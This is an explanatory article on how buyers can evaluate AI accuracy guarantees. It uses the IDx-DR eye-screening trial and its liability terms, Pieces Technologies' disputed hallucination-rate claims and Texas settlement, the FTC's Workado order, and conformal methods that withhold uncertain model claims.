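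An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in the clinics, where novices took the photographs, the patients were less selected and the reference images showed more of the retina. A buyer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13.

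Eye specialists miss cases too. In Second Opinion Podcast's *A Second Opinion with Dr. Michael Abramoff*, the founder said experienced ophthalmologists have a sensitivity of about 30% to 40%. The trial paper cites three earlier studies that found 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies tested different patients, so they are a rough guide at best. The highest figure makes the system's advantage look much smaller.

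### Patients without a result

The system gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 patients for whom the researchers had a reference grade, and ten of those 33 had the disease. The published sensitivity excludes these patients. The table below uses the raw counts to show the effect of including them.

| Treatment of the 33 refused patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
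| Sent home as if healthy | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| Referred to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The FDA gives the number of refusals as 38 in some places, but also says that ten of them had the disease, so the sensitivities don't change.

All three calculations are legitimate. The first measures how the software performs when it gives an answer. The other two measure the whole screening service, including what the clinic does with patients the software can't diagnose. If the clinic follows the FDA's warnings and refers those patients, it catches slightly more cases and sends more healthy people to specialists.

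With only 4% of patients refused, the difference is small. It could be much larger in a clinic that uses the system differently. In the trial, 24% of the patients who got a result needed eye drops first. A busy clinic that skipped the drops would probably get results for only about 73% of its patients. If it then sent the rest home, and the system refused sick and healthy patients equally often, the sensitivity of the service would be:

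0.73 × 0.874 ≈ 64%

If the clinic instead referred every patient who got no result, sensitivity would rise to about 91%, but about a third of its healthy patients would go to a specialist. The software would be equally accurate in both cases. A contract should therefore limit refusals and also specify what happens to the patients who get no result.

Another 40 patients in the trial had no reference grade to compare with the system's result. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The lower end of the confidence interval for that estimate, 76.7%, was still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

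### Later trials and everyday use

The Technology Association of Iowa's *Digital Diagnostics* (2024) reports that more than 600 locations in 36 states had adopted the system, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 paper, cites a company figure of over 1,000 clinics. These figures show demand, but a clinic also needs to know how often staff like its own get a usable image and how often the diagnosis is right.

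Developers have run further prospective trials of autonomous eye screening, though with different products. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a company-funded study of LumineticsGo, a successor to IDx-DR, at eight primary-care sites in 2023. The new system uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company could not assume that the 2018 results applied to these images, so it tested the system on new patients. The researchers publicly registered their endpoints on 29 March, nearly four weeks after they began enrolling patients. Registering them before enrollment began would have been better evidence that nobody adjusted the plan.

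*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a competing system, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients. A reading centre again provided the reference diagnosis. Most of the researchers work for the developer, AEYE Health.

A clinic that uses the original system can't predict how well it will perform from trials of other cameras and algorithms. The clinic can easily measure how often it gets a usable result, because the software reports every refusal. Checking the sensitivity is more expensive. In the part of the 2018 trial that did not target people with high blood sugar, 97 of 500 patients had the disease. At that rate, a clinic would have to pay specialists to examine about 500 patients to find 100 cases, and it would still know the sensitivity only to within 6 or 7 percentage points.

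### What liability the company accepts

Abràmoff said in the podcast, recorded around the start of 2020, that "we as a company assume liability, medical liability for the autonomous AI", just as a doctor would. He justified this in Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* by arguing that a primary-care doctor who uses the system is outsourcing the diagnosis, and so should not be liable for its performance. The company has repeated the position since, and in Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* Abràmoff said it had been "practicing" this for years.

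*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous medical AI as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. By that definition, a developer who advertises a system as autonomous but leaves the liability with the doctor is misdescribing the product.

The promise has conditions. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a literature review, summarises the view of Abràmoff and his co-authors that the creator should be liable for harm if the clinic used the device properly and within its authorised use ("on label"), while the clinic remains responsible for using it properly. If the system clears an eligible patient who has retinopathy, the company would face the claim. The clinic would face it if staff used a different camera, tested somebody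 who already had a diagnosis, or ignored an instruction to refer the patient.

IDx also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. The insurance matters to a client because a small company's promise to pay is worth little if a large claim would bankrupt it.

These public statements leave out terms that a client would want to know, such as the maximum payout and whether the company also covers the clinic's legal costs. Those terms belong in the contract. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, point out that developers may negotiate a cap on their total liability to a hospital, or require the hospital to compensate them when its own staff are at fault. They also note that a developer whose contract promises the performance that the FDA cleared could be in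 breach if the system falls short.

Accepting liability for harm is different from guaranteeing a failure rate. If the system's sensitivity in one clinic fell to 70%, the company would owe nothing under a liability promise until a missed case injured a patient and the patient made a claim. The outcome of that claim would be uncertain, because a product with a published sensitivity of 87% will miss some patients even when it works as described. Saenz and colleagues expect real clarity only once courts have decided such cases.

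The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, supports the company's position. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* quotes the AMA's policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability". The AMA also wants anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system to bear the liability. The policy is not law, and it clearly benefits the AMA's members.

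In June 2026 the AMA also resolved to push for laws requiring AI tools to work with a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). IDx-DR could probably meet that requirement, since a doctor or other provider has to order the test and explain the result. But the more a doctor directs the use of a system, the easier it may be for a developer to argue that the doctor shares the blame.

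### Why a narrow use makes liability affordable

An insurer or developer needs to estimate the number and size of claims to expect. The 2018 trial gives a rough estimate of the errors behind those claims: in every 1,000 similar patients, the system would miss about 31 who have more than mild retinopathy.

Most of those patients would be in no immediate danger. Of the 25 people the system missed in the trial, 24 had the lowest grade that counted and no significant swelling visible in the reference photographs. The system detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling found by the thickness scan, the system detected 47 of 51. So it would miss between one and five cases of sight-threatening disease per 1,000 patients, depending on which reference test a court or contract accepted.

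Retinopathy also tends to progress slowly, so the FDA reasoned that a patient whom the system misses will often get another chance at the next screening. This argument works only if the patient returns and the disease has become easier to see. Repeating the test the same week would be of little use, because a system this consistent will tend to repeat its mistakes. When researchers had 24 people go through the whole imaging process ten times each, 23 got the same answer every time the system gave one.

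False alarms do even less harm, because they send patients with healthy eyes to an eye examination that people with diabetes are supposed to have every year anyway.

The narrow use also spares the company from answering for other diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five. The six misses were not product failures, because IDx never offered to detect glaucoma and the FDA warns patients not to rely on the system for it. A developer who promised to detect any eye disease would need a trial for each one and could face claims over any of them.

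Clients still pay for the protection. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) lists liability protection among the costs that a developer recovers through the price of each test. A consultancy's sponsored article in MedTech Dive argues that the arrangement also helped sales, because doctors would have adopted IDx-DR much more slowly if the company had not addressed their fear of malpractice suits.

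### When the software changes

The 2018 trial tested one locked version, so the FDA also required a protocol that defines how large a change has to be before the company must apply for a new clearance.

The company did later apply with a changed version. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the company tested version 2.3 on data from the 2018 trial and measured a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as before. Reusing the data costs little and allows a direct comparison on the same patients. But the test can't reveal problems with patients or conditions that differ from those of 2017. The data also become less convincing each time a developer uses them, because developers can come to favour changes that happen to suit those images.

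A predetermined change control plan lets a developer get approval for certain changes in advance. The developer describes the changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that meet the plan's conditions without a new application. An eye-screening company might, for example, plan to retrain its image-quality check every year and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity on a fresh set of patients stays above 85%. It could not use the plan to start diagnosing glaucoma, because that would change the intended use. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in 2023 and final guidance in December 2024.

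Such a plan helps a client because it sets the test before anyone knows how the update performs, much as the 2018 trial did for the original product. The client should still ask for notice of each update and for the test results, since a guarantee tied to one version may otherwise lapse unnoticed.

Monitoring after sale is less settled. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI devices proposed pilot projects to track performance in real use, as Saenz and colleagues describe. The FDA's specific conditions for IDx-DR and later products of its type cover clinical testing, operator training, labelling and software changes, but they don't require the developer to keep measuring sensitivity in clinics. Complaints are a poor substitute because a patient whom the system wrongly clears doesn't know about the error, and if a specialist finds the disease two years later, it may be impossible to tell whether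 the patient already had it when screened.

### The evidence behind other cleared devices

A client should not assume that every FDA-cleared AI device has evidence as strong as IDx-DR's. IDx applied through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device, so it had no earlier product to use as a comparison. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a new trial with patients. For example, version 2.3 of IDx-DR went through the 510(k) route based on the old data.

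The objection applies less to eye screening than to many other uses, because the FDA's decision on IDx-DR also set rules for later products of the same kind. Developers must supply clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. They must also measure how much results vary between operators and cameras.

In other fields, "FDA-cleared" means that the product may be sold for its stated use, and the client has to look up the evidence separately. The FDA's published summary of its decision is a good place to start. It can show which version the developer tested, whether the test used new patients or stored data, and how many patients had no result.

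## A promised hallucination rate for hospital summaries

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its eye-screening system without promising a failure rate, but Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, did promise one. Its software reads a hospital patient's electronic record and writes a summary for the patient's doctors, nurses and case managers. The record can run to 6,000 pages, according to D Magazine, while the summary is about 100 words long, according to Hospital Management.

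Software of this kind sometimes hallucinates, meaning it writes something the record does not support. If a summary wrongly states that a patient has finished a course of antibiotics, a doctor who has just come on shift may stop the treatment. Checking every summary against the record would prevent this, but it would use up the time the software is supposed to save. Hospitals therefore had good reason to want a guaranteed hallucination rate.

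### The promise

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. The company said it contractually guaranteed its low rate through a programme called SafeRead. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, added that the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

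The announcement gave a rate and roughly described the population it covered, but it did not define "severe", mention a confidence level, or state what Pieces would owe a hospital if the rate turned out higher. The contracts may have covered these points.

The opening lines of the August announcement gave the rate as "<.001", or less than 0.1%. Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* quoted the company's rate as "under 0.001%", which is 100 times lower. In a million summaries, the first claim allows up to 1,000 severe errors and the second allows up to 10. The software may have improved that much, or somebody may have added a percent sign to the old figure.

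D Magazine left out the word "severe" when it reported that, according to Pieces, just 0.1% of the summaries had errors. This turned a claim about severe errors into a claim about all errors.

### The settlement in Texas

By 2024 Pieces was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. That September, the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement with the company and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

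The Attorney General did not announce a corrected rate. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation had involved an interview and extensive documents about the company's metrics and calculations. The Attorney General's office did not respond when asked how it had investigated, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the company checked a sample of summaries against patient records.

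Pieces paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) notes. The company accepted duties that last five years, though it can ask to end them after the first year. If it advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, as Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and possible harms.

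Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its rate accurately. It objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It also said the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it had spent several years building its own. If so, a hospital could not have known what the advertised rate meant unless Pieces explained its system.

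The dispute did not stop Pieces from raising money or winning clients. A week before the settlement, it raised $25 million from investors including two health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. One of them, Children's Health, was also a client. MetroHealth, the Ohio health system that took part in the study of Epic's second sepsis model, chose Pieces in 2025.

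Later that year, Smarter Technologies (2025) bought the company and built its software into a product called SmarterNotes. The announcement promises that "every note is accurate" and lists measured results, such as faster discharge summaries and a fivefold return on investment, but it doesn't include an error rate.

### What it would cost to check the rate

By the rule of three, a client needs to check about 300,000 representative summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain one.

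Somebody has to check those summaries against the records. Researchers at the AI startup Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst timed this work in 2024 and found that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

| Rate to confirm | Summaries to review, with no severe error | Hours at 92 minutes each | Years of full-time work (2,000 hours a year) |
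|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | 300,000 | 460,000 | 230 |

Pieces could have confirmed its first claim by employing a few reviewers for a year, but confirming the later claim the same way would have taken 230 reviewers.

The estimate may be too high for this product. The summaries in the Mendel study were 500 words long, and the clinicians were looking for every kind of error. If a 100-word summary took a fifth of the time, the review would still need 92,000 hours, or 46 years of work. The saving would probably be smaller, because the patient's record would be just as long.

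The estimate is too low in other ways. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the promised rate, a sample of 300,000 summaries would contain 1.5 severe errors on average and would have about a 22% chance (e^−1.5) of containing none, so the developer would fail the test nearly four times out of five despite keeping its promise. If reviewers find one severe error, the sample has to grow to about 474,000 summaries to support the same bound.

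The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Pieces wrote about 14 summaries per patient, and a mistake in Monday's summary may well return on Tuesday because the software reads the same confusing record. So 300,000 summaries of about 22,000 patients are weaker evidence than 300,000 summaries that each cover a different patient.

### Cheaper checks and the errors they add

According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces selected summaries at random, and a second AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed only the flagged summaries, decided whether the errors were severe, and corrected them.

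This saves a great deal of work, but the physician never sees an error that the detector misses. The confirmed rate therefore has to be adjusted:

true rate = confirmed rate / share of severe errors that the detector catches

Suppose physicians confirm 8 severe errors in a million summaries. If the detector catches every severe error, the true rate is 0.8 per 100,000 and the promise holds, but if it catches only half, the true rate is 1.6 per 100,000 and the promise is broken.

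The share of errors that the detector catches is hard to measure when errors are this rare. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, finding 100 would take about 10 million summaries, roughly as many documents as Pieces had produced by the time of its sale. Developers can plant false statements in summaries and count how many the detector finds, but planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own.

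Detectors also raise false alarms. The one in the Mendel study, which Mendel itself developed, tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations. It also found some that the human experts had missed, so physician review is imperfect too. If reviewers catch only 90% of severe errors, a sample of 300,000 in which they find none supports a bound of about 1.1 per 100,000.

A hospital could instead concentrate on risky cases, such as patients with long stays or many changes of medication. This is a good way to find errors and fix the software, but it does little to establish the error rate. Suppose 5% of summaries are risky and the hospital checks all of them. To confirm an overall rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, it would still need to check about 285,000 summaries sampled from the other 95% and find no severe errors. It could skip those checks only by assuming that the ordinary cases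 contain no severe errors.

The easiest way to measure the hallucination rate is to count how often clinicians edit the summaries. In the August 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of a Houston hospital cited the low percentage of edits as a sign of quality. But clinicians only edit the errors they notice, and they may check less carefully if they trust the software.

### The unit and the judge

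A hallucination rate also depends on what the developer divides by. The table below expresses one level of performance, 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, in four ways. It uses Pieces' figures for summaries and patients and an assumed length of five sentences per summary.

| Unit | Rate of severe errors |
|---|---|
| Word (100 per summary) | 1 in 100,000, or 0.001% |
| Sentence (5 per summary) | 1 in 5,000, or 0.02% |
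| Summary | 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% |
| Patient (about 14 summaries) | up to 1 in 72, or 1.4% |

The rate per summary happens to equal Pieces' earlier figure of 0.1%, and the rate per word equals its later figure of 0.001%. A developer could therefore get from the first figure to the second by changing the unit, without removing any errors. There is no evidence that Pieces did this, and Amarasingham spoke of errors per summary. But "<1 per 100,000" has no unit, so a hospital would have to ask what was counted. The rate per patient may matter most to the hospital, since one severe error during a stay can cause harm.

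The unit also affects comparisons. Pieces compared its 0.1% rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of medical records. A whole record can contain far more mistakes than 100 words can, so the two percentages don't show that the software is more accurate than the people who write the records.

The rate also depends on who judges the errors and which definition they use. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Abridge, a company that sells AI-written medical notes, uses the word only for errors that most clinicians would expect to affect care badly or that carry a real chance of substantial harm. It may also grade errors as less severe if readers can easily recognise them.

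Suppose a note contains a made-up family history of diabetes, and the doctor orders an unnecessary blood test as a result. The error is major by the first definition because it changed the patient's management, but it might not be major by the second, since most clinicians would expect little harm from a blood test.

### Two published measurements

Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus, which develops AI software for writing clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to turn 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations into notes. Two doctors used the researchers' review platform, CREOLA, to check every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

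The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these as major, or 0.65% of all sentences. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so even at that rate there was nearly one major hallucination for every five notes.

The average includes versions that nobody would sell. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, a step meant to improve the result. It produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while a simpler version had produced 4 and the best experiment only 1. Small changes to the instructions can change the error rate by a large factor, which is a good reason to tie a guarantee to a specific version.

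The best result was 1 bad note in 25, but the true share could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose that version after trying many on a small set of transcripts, and a version chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new cases.

A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions. The doctors found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences contained relevant information missing from the notes, and they rated 286 of these omissions as major. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A developer who promises only a low hallucination rate can meet it by making the software write less, which can mean fewer hallucinations but more omissions. Methods that withhold uncertain claims are designed to make this trade. A client should ask for limits on both kinds of error.

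Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025, in which Stanford researchers tested their own tool on a 24-bed hospital unit. The results were published in May 2026. Every morning, the unit's 11 physicians received draft discharge summaries by email and could use or ignore them. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

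The hallucination rate depends heavily on which inaccuracies count as hallucinations. If a hallucination is any statement that the record does not support, many of the inaccuracies would probably count, and the rate could be closer to 20% than to 2%.

The physicians also judged that 88 summaries had no potential for harm, 21 had mild potential and 1 was likely to cause moderate harm. These ratings add up to 110, so they must cover a slightly different set of summaries from the other feedback. The moderate case concerned a patient who had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The summary did not mention that the patient had already completed the treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later decided that this summary posed no risk.

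Nobody reported a severe risk in the 110 summaries, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The pilot also relied on busy physicians to notice and report errors, and their impressions were not always accurate. They believed the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most 3 minutes.

| Source | Unit | Who judged | Result |
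|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | Two doctors, with a senior clinician for disagreements | 1.47% hallucinated, 0.65% major |
| Stanford | Summary | The physicians using the tool | 2% with hallucinations, 20% with inaccuracies, none with severe risk |
| Mendel study, GPT-4o model | 500-word summary | Trained clinicians | 42% with incorrect information |
| Pieces Technologies, August 2023 | Summary | AI detector, then a physician | Under 0.1% with severe hallucinations |

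None of these studies tested Pieces' software, which produced shorter summaries than the systems they tested. But the best version in the CREOLA experiments had 1 major hallucination in 25 notes, 4,000 times the rate that Pieces later advertised. Better software and shorter texts may explain some of that gap. A narrower definition of "severe" and errors that the detector missed could easily explain much of the rest.

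### The evidence regulators expect

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, dealt with a simpler accuracy claim in 2025. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. Workado's customers were mainly marketers and other writers, and the company said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

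According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% from their results on academic text and ran no tests of its own. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

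This is distribution shift, and evidence of it was already public when Workado made its claim. Workado also advertised the tool for text from other AI models, such as Claude and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on text from ChatGPT.

In its announcement, the FTC called 53% the tool's accuracy on general text and compared the tool to a coin toss. The complaint shows that 53% is the sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that the tool catches. If that figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the tool correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written ones, while a coin toss would have cleared only half. The comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but too harsh for the tool overall.

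Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it each time it makes the claim, so a test of an old version might not support an advertisement for a new one.

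The order also lists the records that Workado must keep:

- the test data, where they came from and how many cases of each type they contain
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected uses of the product
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong answers for each type of case

The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it, Section 5 of the FTC Act, prohibits deceptive business practices in general. Texas used a similar state law against Pieces, and Law360 reports that the Massachusetts attorney general has warned companies against misrepresenting the reliability of AI systems. In 2023 guidance, the FTC also warned that a performance claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.

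These laws govern what a developer may claim. They don't set a maximum error rate, and a developer can comply by not advertising a figure. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to independent testing, but the agency considered it enough to require the company to have sufficient evidence for its claims.

A client can ask for the same records before signing a contract. A hospital considering Pieces' guarantee would also have needed to know how many summaries physicians had read among those the detector did not flag.

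## Guaranteeing an error rate by withholding uncertain claims

Pieces Technologies measured its software's error rate and then advertised it. A developer can also choose the error rate first and have the system withhold enough of its least certain claims to meet that rate. Statisticians call this selective prediction, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) traces the idea to 1970.

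*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to text written by a language model. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, removes those that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer. If a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th US president, the filter should remove the birthplace and keep the presidency. The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, contain no false claims.

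### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases, called the calibration set, to find the confidence threshold below which claims must be removed to meet a target error rate. A developer can't assume that a 90% threshold will keep the error rate below 10%, because claims that a model scores at 90% may be true only 70% of the time.

Suppose an assistant answers employees' questions about their company's travel rules, and the developer wants at least 80% of its answers to be free of false claims. The accepted error rate, α, is 0.2.

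1. The developer collects n past questions that played no part in training, and has the assistant answer them. In this example n is 9.
2. An expert marks every claim in the answers as true or false.
3. For each answer, the developer notes the highest confidence score that any false claim received, or 0 if there were no false claims. Removing every claim at or below that score would make the answer fully correct.
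4. The developer sorts these n scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up, so here it is number ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.
5. From then on, the assistant keeps only claims that score above the threshold.

If the nine scores are 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.71 and 0.88, the threshold is 0.71. If a new answer has five claims that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.30, the system would withhold the last two.

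The guarantee rests on a simple argument about ranks. The answer to a tenth question also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows yet which one it is. If its score is 0.71 or less, the filter removes every false claim. Now assume that the ten questions are exchangeable, which means that they could equally well have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In general, if no two scores are tied:

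1 − α ≤ probability that no false claim remains ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The argument doesn't depend on how the language model works or how good its confidence scores are, though poor scores make the filter remove more claims.

The calibration set does have to contain at least 1/α − 1 answers, which is 19 for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. With nine answers and a 95% target, step 4 calls for the tenth score when there are only nine, so the filter has to remove everything. The rate that Pieces advertised, 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, would require at least 99,999 answers.

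That is only a third of what the rule of three requires, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer who happens to draw easy questions will set the threshold too low and keep using it. With nine calibration answers and an 80% target, the true share of correct answers could easily be 70% or 90%. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of answers are correct, the developer would need to label about 300 answers and set the threshold at the highest of their scores.

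### The 2024 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims and join the remaining claims. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported the claim. They took 50 questions from each of three standard collections and labelled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels.

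| Type of question | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Real Google searches | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The researchers then split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of correct answers closely matched the target. It varied from split to split with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with only 25 answers in each half.

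The filtered answers were often still useful. In one maths problem, GPT-4 got one of three terms wrong, and therefore the total. The filter removed the error and left a correct partial solution with one term to work out. But it removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the user received only a suggestion to try a search engine.

### Correct answers that say very little

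A blank answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. In later tests, the filter often removed much more than it had in 2024, which suggests that this is a serious problem.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the filter to medical answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. With a 90% target, the filter kept only 24% of the claims, or 39% after the researchers improved how it combined several confidence scores. It removed nearly all of a short, sensible answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The researchers instead propose keeping about 70% of the claims and telling the user how likely the result is to be fully correct. For the shingles answer, that probability was 63%, which may be too low for a doctor to rely on.

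*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) used newer but fairly small models. On Google's Gemma-3, with an 80% target, the original method removed between 79% and 88% of all claims, depending on the topic, and about four-fifths of the true ones. This is probably partly because the answers were long. They contained roughly 27 claims on average, and one false claim with a high score is enough to require a strict threshold.

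The problem also affects larger models. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, tested the filter on maths answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and found that it left very many incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The problem is particularly bad in maths because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the filter to such steps. Emmenegger and colleagues keep answers whole instead. Their system writes 20 answers to each question, discards those whose combined score is below a calibrated threshold, and either gives one of the rest or abstains. The maths answers it gave were more complete than the filtered ones, but the biographies it gave were slightly more likely than filtered ones to contain a false claim. The system could still meet its target because abstentions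 count as correct.

A client should therefore ask about the error rate among the answers that people actually receive:

error rate among delivered answers ≤ α / (1 − share left blank)

If α is 10% and the system withholds 60% of its answers, all the errors may fall among the 40% it delivers, so a quarter of the delivered answers could be wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the error rate among delivered answers as the one a safe system has to control.

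Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of answers that aren't blank and whether the claims left after filtering are enough to answer the question. They gave their models reference texts that contained or implied the answer, so a blank response was clearly a failure. The filter produced many blank responses at high factuality targets, and using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help.

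### An average over all questions

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Rubashevskii and colleagues used one threshold for eight topics, with a target of 80% fully correct answers. After filtering, 88% of Gemma-3's answers about films were fully correct, but only 65% of its answers about artworks were. A client who asked mostly about artworks would get fully correct answers much less often than the developer had promised.

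A guarantee for each individual question would be better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why that is impossible without further assumptions. In their example, a doctor tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points, and such statements are right for 95% of patients. The statements could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

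Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with showing that a method can guarantee 95% to every individual patient only by predicting ranges that are infinitely wide on average. When patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight, no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the old records provide no information about the new patient unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly. A text filter's equivalent of an infinitely wide range is a blank answer.

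Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker promise of 95% for every possible subgroup that contains at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the errors fell within one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They proved that essentially no method does better, so the weaker promise also leads to very wide ranges.

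The practical solution is to name the groups in advance. If the developer sets a separate threshold for each topic, the guarantee holds within each topic. Rubashevskii and colleagues did this for Gemma-3, and between 79% and 81% of answers were fully correct in each of the eight topics. This requires more labelling, since eight topics with a 99% target need at least 8 × 99 = 792 labelled answers. Groups may also overlap, since a new employee can ask a legal question. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method that works for any finite list of groups, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to groups with probabilistic membership.

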